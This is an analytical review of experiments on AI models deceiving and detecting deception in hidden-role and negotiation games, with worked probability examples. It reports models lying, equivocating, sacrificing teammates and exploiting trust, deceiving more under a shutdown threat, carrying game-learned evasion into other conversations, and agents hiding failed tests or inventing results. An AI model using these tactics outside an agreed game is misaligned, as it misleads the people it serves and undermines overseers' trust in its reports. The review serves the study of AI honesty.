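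Researchers could test this by changing the diary. Duffy and colleagues already replay single turns between 30 and 120 times to compare prompts. They could replay the turn on which France invaded Italy, using the original diary in half the replays and one containing a plan to keep the peace in the rest. If France attacked much less often with the second diary, the diary would be influencing its orders. If it attacked just as often, reading the diary would be a poor way to predict what France was going to do.

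## Inferring hidden roles in Werewolf, Avalon and Blood on the Clocktower

Diplomacy players can change their plans until they submit their orders, so even a truthful diary entry may soon be out of date. In Werewolf and similar games, a player's secret side stays the same, so evidence from the first day is still useful on the last. Players try to work out each other's roles and use them to predict what everyone will do. A werewolf will usually protect the other werewolves and try to get villagers eliminated, but the werewolves' choice of whom to kill each night is still a hidden intention.

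Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) describes Werewolf as a contest between an uninformed majority and an informed minority. The werewolves know everyone's side, so they can think about what the villagers will infer from each vote and act to mislead them.

### What one vote reveals

Suppose seven people are playing, two of them are werewolves, and Ana is a villager. Two of the six other players are werewolves, so from Ana's point of view Ben has a 1/3 chance of being one. The group then votes on whether to eliminate a suspect, and Ben votes to spare her. Ana thinks that werewolves spare suspects with probability 0.8, since the suspect is often their partner, and that villagers do so with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Ben is a werewolf is now

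(1/3 × 0.8) / (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.5) = 0.267 / 0.600, or about 44%.

The calculation is shorter with odds. Ben's odds start at 1 to 2, and his vote multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. If he later spares another suspect and Ana treats that vote as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by 1.6 again and the probability reaches 56%. If he had voted to eliminate the first suspect, the factor would have been 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the probability would have dropped to 17%.

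Roles are also linked, because there are exactly two werewolves. Suppose the others outvote Ben, and the suspect turns out to be a werewolf. Only one werewolf is left among the five other players, so Ben's starting probability is now 1/5 instead of 1/3. With the same voting rates, his vote raises it to only 29%. He now looks less suspicious than he did before anyone knew the suspect's role, even though he defended a werewolf. To account for this, Ana needs to consider combinations of roles, starting with the 15 possible pairs of werewolves among the other six players.

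If Ben is a werewolf and expects Ana to reason like this, he can vote against his own partner and lower Ana's estimate to 17%. Ana can't keep using the old rates if werewolves do this regularly. If they spared suspects exactly half the time, as villagers do, she would learn nothing from Ben's vote and her estimate would stay at 1/3.

A werewolf who votes like a villager to avoid suspicion sometimes gives up a vote that would have saved a partner. But if four of the others already want Ben's partner out, he can't save her and loses nothing by joining them. A vote against a werewolf who would have been voted out anyway is therefore weak evidence of innocence, and Ana should pay more attention to close votes.

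### DeepRole in Avalon

Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games*, built DeepRole, a program that makes this kind of calculation explicitly. It plays five-player *The Resistance: Avalon*, in which three players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies. The Spies know each other. One Resistance member, Merlin, also knows who the Spies are but has to hide it, because if the Resistance wins, a Spy called the Assassin guesses who Merlin is. If the guess is correct, the Spies win instead.

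In each round, a player proposes two or three people for a mission, and everyone votes openly on the proposal. If a majority approves, the people on the mission secretly choose success or failure. Resistance members must choose success, and a single failure ruins the mission. Everyone learns how many people chose failure, but not who they were. The Resistance wins if three missions succeed, and the Spies win if three fail.

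There are 60 ways to assign the roles, since any of the five players can be Merlin, any of the other four the Assassin, and any of the remaining three the second Spy. DeepRole keeps a probability for each assignment and updates them as follows:

1. It starts with all 60 assignments equally likely.
2. For each assignment, it calculates how likely every player would have been to act as they did if they held that role, and multiplies these probabilities together.
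3. It sets the probability of any assignment that contradicts the results of the missions to zero.
4. It rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.

Suppose two players in a five-player game go on a mission and one of them chooses failure. A Resistance member who stayed behind knows that two of the other four players are Spies, which allows six possible pairs. The result rules out the pair who also stayed behind, so the chance that each player on the mission is a Spy rises from 1/2 to 3/5, even before DeepRole considers how anyone voted. DeepRole rules out this pair in a separate step because its second step treats each player's actions separately. The second step alone could not rule out two Resistance members on the mission, because it would assume that each chose success and does not account for the fact that somebody must have chosen failure.

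DeepRole takes the probabilities in the second step from its own strategy, so it assumes other players act as it would in their place. It calculates that strategy with counterfactual regret minimisation, which extends regret matching to games with a long sequence of moves. Neural networks estimate each side's chances in later rounds, so the program doesn't have to calculate to the end of the game. Serrino and colleagues trained DeepRole without any human games.

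They then put DeepRole on ProAvalon, an online game site, and collected 2,189 games between mixed groups of people and copies of the program. The human players knew which players were DeepRole and could chat freely, but DeepRole neither read nor wrote messages. The table shows how often the fifth player's side won, with standard errors.

| Fifth player | Joining four people | Joining four copies of DeepRole |
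|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | 60.0% ± 5.5 | 46.9% ± 0.6 |
| A person | 48.1% ± 1.2 | 38.8% ± 1.3 |

The result with four people comes from only 80 games. DeepRole was a Spy in 43 of them, or 54%, compared with the expected 40%, and Spies win more often. With the usual mix of roles, it would have won about 58%, a lead of about 10 points with a standard error of nearly 6. DeepRole was therefore probably a better teammate than the average person on the site. Its lead among copies of itself is much clearer, although it may have done better in those groups because all the copies played alike.

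DeepRole and DORA both learned without human games, yet DeepRole succeeded with people in Avalon, while DORA failed to fit in with human-like players in Diplomacy. One likely reason is that an Avalon player has few actions to choose from, and the rules give some of them a definite meaning. If a mission fails, there was a Spy on it, whatever conventions the players follow. Small versions of Avalon can even be solved exactly. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) reports solutions to several, with up to six players, after simplifications that reduced the largest to 2.2 million distinct situations a player could face.

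### Language models in Werewolf and Among Us

DeepRole ignored conversation, which makes up most of these games when people play them. Language models can use what players say as well as how they vote. In early 2026 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, added Werewolf to a public leaderboard for language models. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in January. The models could spot when a player's votes didn't match their claims, and use this to persuade the models' own teammates.

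*The Perfect Bluff* (Yui, 2026) describes an eight-player game from the leaderboard. One villager was the Seer, who can learn other players' roles at night, and another was the Doctor, who can protect someone from the werewolves. The Doctor had stopped three of the first four killings, and the group had eliminated one of the two werewolves. Everyone knew that a Doctor had been saving people, but the others didn't know who it was. The last werewolf, Gemini 3 Pro, then claimed to be the Doctor. The real Doctor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, pleaded with the others and brought up an old accusation by the Seer, who had since died. GPT-5.2 believed Gemini because of inconsistencies in the real Doctor's story, and the werewolves won.

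Yui (2026) argues that this confident manner is typical, based on a companion analysis of 882,510 messages from 31,479 games on the leaderboard. Research on human liars has often found that they hedge and try to distance themselves from the lie, but these models mostly did neither when they lied.

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, found almost the opposite in Among Us, a game in which crewmates try to finish tasks while one or more impostors secretly kill them. Players meet to discuss their suspicions and can vote to eject someone. The researchers ran 1,100 text-based games with four to eight players, 100 for each of eleven combinations of crewmates and impostors. Llama 3.2, a model from 2024, played every role.

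Gemini classified 91.2% of the deceptive remarks as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal language that misleads, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened." It classified only 2.2% as outright falsehoods and 0.7% as concealing a relevant fact. None of these types predicted who would win.

Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training against false statements makes vagueness the safer option for models. That may be right for Llama 3.2, but Gemini 3 Pro lied directly. Milkowski and Weninger also found more equivocation in games with more ejections, which they interpret as a response to suspicion. A simpler explanation is that games with more ejections have more meetings, so players make more statements of every kind. Some of the vagueness may not have been deceptive, since a weak model can be vague even when it has nothing to hide.

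### A sacrificed teammate in Blood on the Clocktower

Blood on the Clocktower is a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. An evil team, led by the Demon, kills a player each night, and everyone votes each day on whom to execute. The good team wins by executing the Demon. Every player has a special power, and many good players receive information about the others, though some of it may be false.

For Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, language models played 386 games, with copies of one model making up the whole good team and copies of another making up the whole evil team. Patel then calculated Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came out about 430 points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The expected win rate for a gap of 430 is

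1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)), or about 92%.

Patel attributes the improvement to better coordination, better strategic reasoning and greater coherence over a long game. But teammates in these games were always copies of each other, so we can't tell from the results how well Astra would conspire with a different model. The Diplomacy experiments with self-play give some reason to expect that to be harder.

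In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. Harper, the Demon, pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power helps the evil team even after the Baron dies. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him: "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."

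The Undertaker is a good player who learns the role of anyone the group executes. After Harper accused Alex, the good team executed him, and the Undertaker announced that Alex really had been the Baron. Harper became the most trusted player and later won.

Suppose the good team had thought there was an even chance that Harper was honest, and that an honest Investigator's accusation is right 80% of the time. If players think that a lying Demon would name a real teammate only 10% of the time, the Undertaker's news raises Harper's chance of being honest to

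0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

If they thought a lying Demon would make a correct accusation 40% of the time, the chance would rise only to 67%. At 80%, the chance would stay at 50%, because honest and dishonest players would be equally likely to make a correct accusation. These numbers are invented, but in the real plan, too, Alex's death was convincing evidence only if the good team assumed that evil players don't give up their teammates.

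Harper's accusation and the Undertaker's report were both true. The evil team used the good team's most reliable source of information to support a lie about Harper's role. Opus 5.5 might have been more careful if it had asked what the evil team lost. The Undertaker revealed that Alex was the Baron, and the evil team loses little by sacrificing a Baron, just as a werewolf loses little by voting against a doomed partner.

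In a game where Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Opus 4.6, the evil team tried to exploit another inference. The good team had correctly identified the Demon, Jules, but one of Jules's teammates would become the new Demon if Jules died. This teammate joined the calls to execute Jules and proposed that if the game went on afterwards, the group should execute Harper next. Harper was the Saint, a good player whose execution would immediately lose the game for the good team. He was so sure Jules was the Demon that he called the proposed test a "fair deal".

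If the game continues after an execution, players can conclude that the dead player wasn't the Demon only if nobody can inherit the role. A program that lists every possible role assignment, as DeepRole does, would still have considered that Jules was the Demon and another player had inherited the role. Opus 4.6 had to think of this unprompted, while one of the Demon's teammates argued for the simpler explanation that Jules had never been the Demon.

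Patel chose these games because they were impressive, so they don't show how often the models come up with such plans. He also found that current models are still limited in planning and reasoning over a long game. According to The Decoder, a werewolf also sacrificed a teammate in an earlier test by Foaster. In the same test, Kimi-K2 falsely claimed to be the witch and got the real witch eliminated.

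### Whether models deceive better than they detect

Several researchers have concluded that language models are better at deceiving than at noticing deception. *WOLF*, by Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, measures the two abilities separately in Werewolf and describes models as convincing deceivers but weak detectors. Milkowski and Weninger cite an earlier Among Us study that found the same gap in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

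It is hard to test whether players are better at deceiving than at detecting deception, because every successful deception is also a failure of detection. Win rates don't settle the question, since they depend on the rules. In Milkowski and Weninger's games, impostors won more often than crewmates, and their advantage grew when there were more of them, but their deceptive remarks had no measurable effect on winning. They may have won mainly because it is easier to hide than to organise a majority against the right person.

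Comparing a program with people in each role is more informative. DeepRole's results allow this, though only for deception through actions. Its advantage over people was about the same whether it was looking for Spies or hiding as one. When four copies of DeepRole filled the other seats, a fifth copy's side won 8.8 percentage points more often than a person's did when playing for the Resistance, and 7.8 points more often when playing as a Spy.

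Another approach is to compare models with each other in both roles, as Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* does for Werewolf. Each pair of the seven models played ten matches. The Decoder puts GPT-5's overall win rate at 96.7%, which is 58 wins in 60 games. A model that was good at lying but poor at finding liars could hardly have won that often if it played both sides regularly.

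Results from 2026 also give little support for a general gap. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a summary of Patel's results, reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were almost equally good on the evil team. OpenAI's lead came from the good team, where its models were more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. Ranking at the top therefore seems to depend more on detecting lies than on telling them.

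Clocktower Radio, a separate ranking for the same game, has each pair of models play both sides. Kimi K2.6 won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, over 34 matches. MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% as good and only 58% as evil, over 26. These samples are small, and the rules may favour the good team, but MiMo's results suggest that deception is not its main strength.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (2025), a thesis on the game Secret Hitler, points to a different gap, between how well models talk and how deeply they reason about strategy.

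A small experiment in *carrot parsnip a social deduction game for llm evals*, a LessWrong post, measured detection more directly because it included games with no deceiver. Copies of Grok talked with Claude Haiku for three rounds and could then eliminate a player. The group eliminated Haiku in 23 of 50 games when Haiku was secretly the deceiver and in 5 of 50 when everyone was honest, so a dishonest Haiku was 4.6 times as likely to be eliminated as an honest one. In the Werewolf example, evidence that strong would raise Ben's chance of being a werewolf from 33% to about 70%, much more than a single vote does.

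## What these games can show about persuasion and deception elsewhere

In the experiment with Grok and Haiku, the experimenter assigned the roles, so it was clear when Haiku was the deceiver. Outside a game, someone investigating a broken promise rarely knows what the speaker planned or stood to gain, and can't find out what would have happened if the listener had replied differently. This is why researchers use games as *microworlds*, small rule-governed settings in which they can produce, record and measure a behaviour found in the wider world.

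A recording of a sales call gives researchers only the words, but in Diplomacy they can compare a player's plans before a conversation with the final orders, as they did in the games with Cicero. The rules also determine how many supply centres a betrayal gains. If the players are programs, researchers can return to the same position, change one message and run the turn again.

Microworlds are also useful for studying cooperation. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe and colleagues (2020) argue that AI research should pay more attention to how agents can achieve joint gains. They think this requires understanding other agents, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. Diplomacy calls for at least the first three. In *Nature* in 2021, Dafoe and others added that many of AI's famous successes had come in two-player zero-sum games, whereas people can usually find a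 way for both sides to benefit. The abilities needed for cooperation can also do harm, as when Austria and Italy work together to destroy Turkey in Diplomacy.

A sound experiment on deception in a game can still show little about deception elsewhere. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) gives the example of Solly, a program that learned by self-play to match elite human players at a short form of Liar's Poker. Solly bluffs by making bids that misrepresent its hand. The paper rates the example's internal validity as high because these bluffs demonstrably work in the game. But bids in Liar's Poker have no close counterpart in ordinary conversation, and the paper calls the example's ecological validity, or relevance to natural settings, "negligible".

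Negotiation games are closer to ordinary life, but there are still several reasons to doubt that their results apply elsewhere.

| Objection | Design that helps | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The rules allow lying | Give neutral instructions and assign nobody a deceptive role | The scoring may still reward deceit |
| Players have agreed to be deceived | Test the same models where the listener expects the truth | The two tasks differ in other ways too |
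| Payoffs are fixed and relationships end | Vary the rewards and the length of the game | Even a long game is short compared with a career |
| Models may be acting a part | Keep the rules and change the story | Models may recognise any version as a test |
| Copies of a model say little about people | Use human opponents | People may treat a known program differently |
| A win may come from tactics | Remove the messages, or add simple programs as opponents | Talk and tactics may depend on each other |

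### The same game with different stories

In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) designed a game to deal with the first and fourth objections. They worry about what game designers call the "magic circle", a space in which players suspend the normal rules of social life. A model that tells lies inside the circle may only be doing what players do. Another problem is that models may have read strategy guides for well-known games.

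In LieCraft, five models play three missions. Before each mission, every model secretly chooses to be a Cooperator, who tries to complete the mission, or a Defector, who tries to sabotage it. The players then pass round a hand of cards and each secretly plays one. A harmful card doesn't prove that a player is a Defector, because they may have had nothing better to play. Even five Cooperators playing perfectly would play three harmful cards, enough for a lone Defector to sabotage the mission, in about 9% of missions. After each round the players talk, and the Cooperators eventually vote on whom to accuse.

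Olson and colleagues wrote ten versions of the game with the same rules but different settings, including a fantasy quest, an insurance company and a police force. Twelve models played more than 1,000 games. The table shows how often five of the models chose to cooperate.

| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance | Policing | Average of all ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
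| GPT-4o | 71% | 90% | 99% | 86% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 83% | 95% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma3-27B | 85% | 15% | 100% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 13% | 23% | 22% | 20% |

There is some evidence for a magic circle. Nine of the twelve models cooperated less in the fantasy version than they did on average, and Qwen2.5 defected in most fantasy missions but seldom in the others. But the story also affected cooperation in ways unrelated to how game-like it was. Gemma3-27B always cooperated in the insurance company version and almost never in the police version, so anyone who tested it only on insurance would have badly misjudged it.

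These rates are not a simple measure of dishonesty. The researchers set the rewards so that defecting should earn a higher reward on average, to make up for its greater risk, so a Defector may just be trying to score well. In the crime version, cooperating means getting the criminal job done. The models also told few direct lies. In the successful deceptions that the researchers classified, ten of the twelve models told none, and mostly steered the discussion or shifted the blame.

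Other experiments give mixed evidence on how much the label "game" matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when researchers presented the same decision as a move in a board game. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), changing the theme of a hidden-role game made little visible difference. All 38 models lied at least once in a political version, and so did all six that played a version about snails and slugs. Checking whether a model lied at least once is a weak test, though, because a model that lies in only a tenth of trials has a 65% chance of lying at least once in ten trials.

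### What one sentence can change

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) gave no model a deceptive role and told none to deceive. Four models each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and any model that enters the fourth, the death room, loses 1 point. A model alone in a food room gets 2 points, two models sharing one get 1 each, and three or more get nothing. One model knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone does. The models can talk for 35 seconds before they start choosing.

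If everyone avoids the death room and spreads out as evenly as possible, two models have to share a room. The total is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 points, an average of 1.5 each. If the informed model keeps quiet and the four choose different rooms, one of the others enters the death room and the total is 5, but the informed model gets 2. Honesty therefore raises the group's total by one point but lowers the informed model's score by half a point on average, assuming that chance decides who shares.

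The informed model behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 games. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly, to include staying silent as well as misleading someone. Grok 4.6 mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that put another model in the death room, while Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another model in 90% of its games. The instructions weren't entirely neutral, since they asked every model to maximise its score and told the informed model that its knowledge was secret.

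The researchers then added a sentence telling all four models in each game that one of them knew where the death room was. The deception rate fell sharply in six of the eight models tested, from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. Some of the remaining deception became more blatant. False statements by the informed model about what it knew or whether a room was safe were the main form of deception in only one of the original games, but in 42 of the new ones. In nearly all of those 42, the informed model denied knowing anything. Telling the informed model that the death room was permanently fatal had much less effect. Only Claude Opus 5's deception rate changed substantially, from 100% to 76%.

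Most models' behaviour therefore depended more on what the other players knew than on how much harm those players would suffer. The 73% figure describes these models in one arrangement, and it would be a poor guide to a workplace where everyone knows who has the information. Deception also depended on circumstances in *Lying to Win* (2026). None of its three models deceived anyone in an ordinary competitive game, but under a threat of shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 27% of games and Qwen-3-235B in 42%, while GPT-4o still never did.

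Four Bridges also provides evidence about honest persuasion. In the original games, at least one model entered the death room in 81% of the games in which the informed model had plainly identified it, and in 95% of the rest. Many models doubted the warnings, and those that voiced doubts entered the death room 44% of the time, against 21% for those that didn't. Once everybody knew that someone had the information, the share of honest games in which anyone entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%. The listeners had no proof that a particular speaker was the informed one, but knowing that such a player existed seems to have made a warning much more believable.

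### Signals and actions in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which may differ from the announced one. The actions range from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Because the model states its intention separately from its action, researchers can compare the two without interpreting a conversation.

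Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini did so 50% of the time. When the conflict was at low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but in the middle range, which includes the first use of nuclear weapons, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time.

Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, interprets this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, and quotes Claude's private reasoning before one such attack: "They likely expect continued restraint based on my previous responses". This is good evidence that Claude was exploiting its reputation on that turn, but it doesn't show that Claude had been honest earlier in order to build that reputation, just as Kimi-K2's diary in 1908 didn't show what the model had planned in 1906.

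According to the detailed rules, neither side sees the other's announcement until both have chosen their actions, although another passage describes announcements as a channel of communication within the turn. If the detailed rules are right, a false announcement can't mislead the opponent about the action it accompanies and can only affect what the opponent expects later.

The game also turns some chosen actions into more extreme ones by accident. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced and chose an expanded nuclear campaign on its last turn, but an accident escalated it to all-out nuclear war. The game's record shows GPT-5.2 starting that war, and Payne presents this as the model exploiting its reputation for restraint. In a real crisis, outsiders might never learn that the escalation was accidental. A microworld can log the choice and the accident separately, but researchers still have to use the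 right record when they interpret a model's behaviour.

Payne varied how long the relationship would last. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. If its six wins had fallen at random among those twelve games, a split this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Its behaviour changed more clearly than its results. The median of its highest escalation levels rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000. But the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Good conduct in an open-ended relationship may not last once the end is near, as with Kramár's agent that broke contracts late in the game.

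No model ever made a concession, even a minimal one. This is less alarming than it sounds because the rules give territory to whichever side escalates further, and a side that gains enough territory wins outright. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) simulated a crisis in which two models set their own aims and described their moves freely. The models avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms.

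League and Dawson suggest that the objectives of a game cause escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it instead to training texts full of coercive strategy. The new experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it had only a few runs and differed from Payne's in both its aims and its free choice of moves. The two changes would be easy to test separately.

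### Long games, weak opponents and tactics

Game length can also change which model looks most dangerous. The single-author forum report on 162 games of So Long Sucker compares short games of about 17 turns with long ones of about 54. GPT-OSS won 67% of the short games and 10% of the long ones, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 9% to 90%. In the long games, Gemini often proposed an "alliance bank", in which it would look after the other players' chips. It later declared the bank closed and kept them.

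The author concludes that simple tests underestimate the ability to deceive. That may be true, but Gemini's opponents may also have lost track of the longer games. A reader who played against Kimi said that it kept making mistakes about who held what, and that it claimed players had been eliminated when everyone was still in the game. Gemini could win 90% of games against such opponents without being very good at deception.

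When four copies of Gemini played each other, the bank never appeared. They took turns under a "rotation protocol", and each won about a quarter of the games. The author thinks that Gemini exploits weaker players and cooperates with its equals. Alternatively, copies of one model may tend to propose and accept the same arrangements, as agents trained by self-play do. Games between Gemini and a different model of similar strength would help distinguish these explanations.

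*Cattle Trade* (Müller and Müller, 2026) shows how little a win can reveal about deception, even in a game built around bluffing. Players collect sets of animals through auctions and face-down offers of money, which may consist entirely of worthless cards. The researchers explained the rules neutrally to seven language models and asked each to maximise its expected score. They also entered three simple rule-based programs. One, which tracks every card and estimates how much money its opponents have, ranked above six of the seven language models. Careful spending was more closely associated with success than any single skill, and weak models often bid more than they had.

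Without the simple programs for comparison, readers could easily have credited the winning language models with better bluffing. In games with conversation, removing or scrambling the messages provides a similar check. When researchers did this with Cicero, they found no clear loss of centres among its copies. The experiments with LieCraft, Four Bridges and the nuclear crisis included no human players, so they show how models influence each other, and people may be harder or easier to fool.

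### Whether the behaviour carries over

The most direct test of whether games matter elsewhere is to train a model on them and then give it a different task. He, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on three hidden-role games. The model first imitated winning turns by stronger models, then learned by reinforcement, mainly from whether its side won. Its win rate against the much larger Gemma-3-27B rose from 33% to 81% in the training games, and from 39% to 54% in three games it hadn't trained on.

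The researchers then tested it in 290 conversations from AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product. Another language model played the person asking.

| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winning turns | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
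| After 240 steps of reinforcement | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Outside the games, reinforcement made outright falsehoods less common, but the model replaced them with evasions and omissions, and its rate of truthful answers didn't change significantly. Its behaviour in the games had changed in a similar way. When it was on the hidden side, the share of its speeches accusing a player it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%, while the share stating a known falsehood fell from 13% to 7%. He and colleagues point out that the game's records can disprove a false statement of fact but not a suspicion. The model may have learned in the games to avoid claims that others could check, and continued to avoid them in other conversations.

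This is evidence of transfer, but it comes from one small model, and the researchers did not train a comparison model for as long on something other than games. The fall in falsehoods during the first stage is especially hard to attribute to the games, because the model was imitating GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o as well as Gemma, and its answers became about half as long.

The model's skill at deception transferred less well to a new opponent than its skill at exposing deception. After 180 training steps, its win rate on the hidden side had risen from 52% to 74% against Gemma, but was unchanged at 37.5% against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not played in training. On the majority side, which has to find the hidden players, its win rate rose by about 16 percentage points against both opponents. This is encouraging for the cooperative case, though some of the teamwork was odd. In one Werewolf game, a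 villager said that two players were pushing for Shirley to be a target. The other three villagers, including Shirley, were all controlled by the same model and repeated this word for word. All four then voted out a werewolf, but a human teammate might have found the repetition confusing.

Honesty methods developed outside games can also reduce deception in them. Casey and colleagues tried two existing methods on Qwen3.6-27B, which behaved deceptively in 86% of its Four Bridges games without them. Steering, which shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, reduced deception to zero at its strongest setting. Training the model to give honest answers even when something disturbs its input reduced deception to 6%. Both methods came from work on what models report about themselves, so the deception in Four Bridges probably has something in common with dishonesty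 elsewhere, though the evidence comes from a single model.

Two other experiments suggest that training can change deception in unexpected ways. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained models on antisocial personality traits, and the rate of deceptive lies on a separate task rose from 34% to about 48%. This shows that narrow training can affect lying elsewhere, although the training didn't involve games. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents revised their own strategies to win competitive bids. When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and its deception density rose from 0.64 to 0.78. Rewarding victory therefore doesn't reliably reduce dishonesty, even though it reduced outright falsehoods in the experiment by He and colleagues.

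It is also unclear whether a model that deceives more than others in a game will do so at work. Researchers can now compare models' behaviour in games with their behaviour on tests of work tasks. *DecepEval* (2026) contains 1,532 pairs of tasks, each with one neutral task and one designed to induce deception, in which agents use tools, write code or carry out long projects. An agent might hide a failed test or invent the result of a search. *AgentDecept* (2026) compares agents' reports with logs of what they saw and did, and includes matched versions of its tasks without the pressure to mislead. In these tasks the user expects the truth, so a false report can't be excused as part of a game.

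None of these experiments ranks the same models both in a negotiation game and on such work. Doing so would be fairly simple but would require many models. With eight, as in Four Bridges, the correlation between the two rankings would have to be at least 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.
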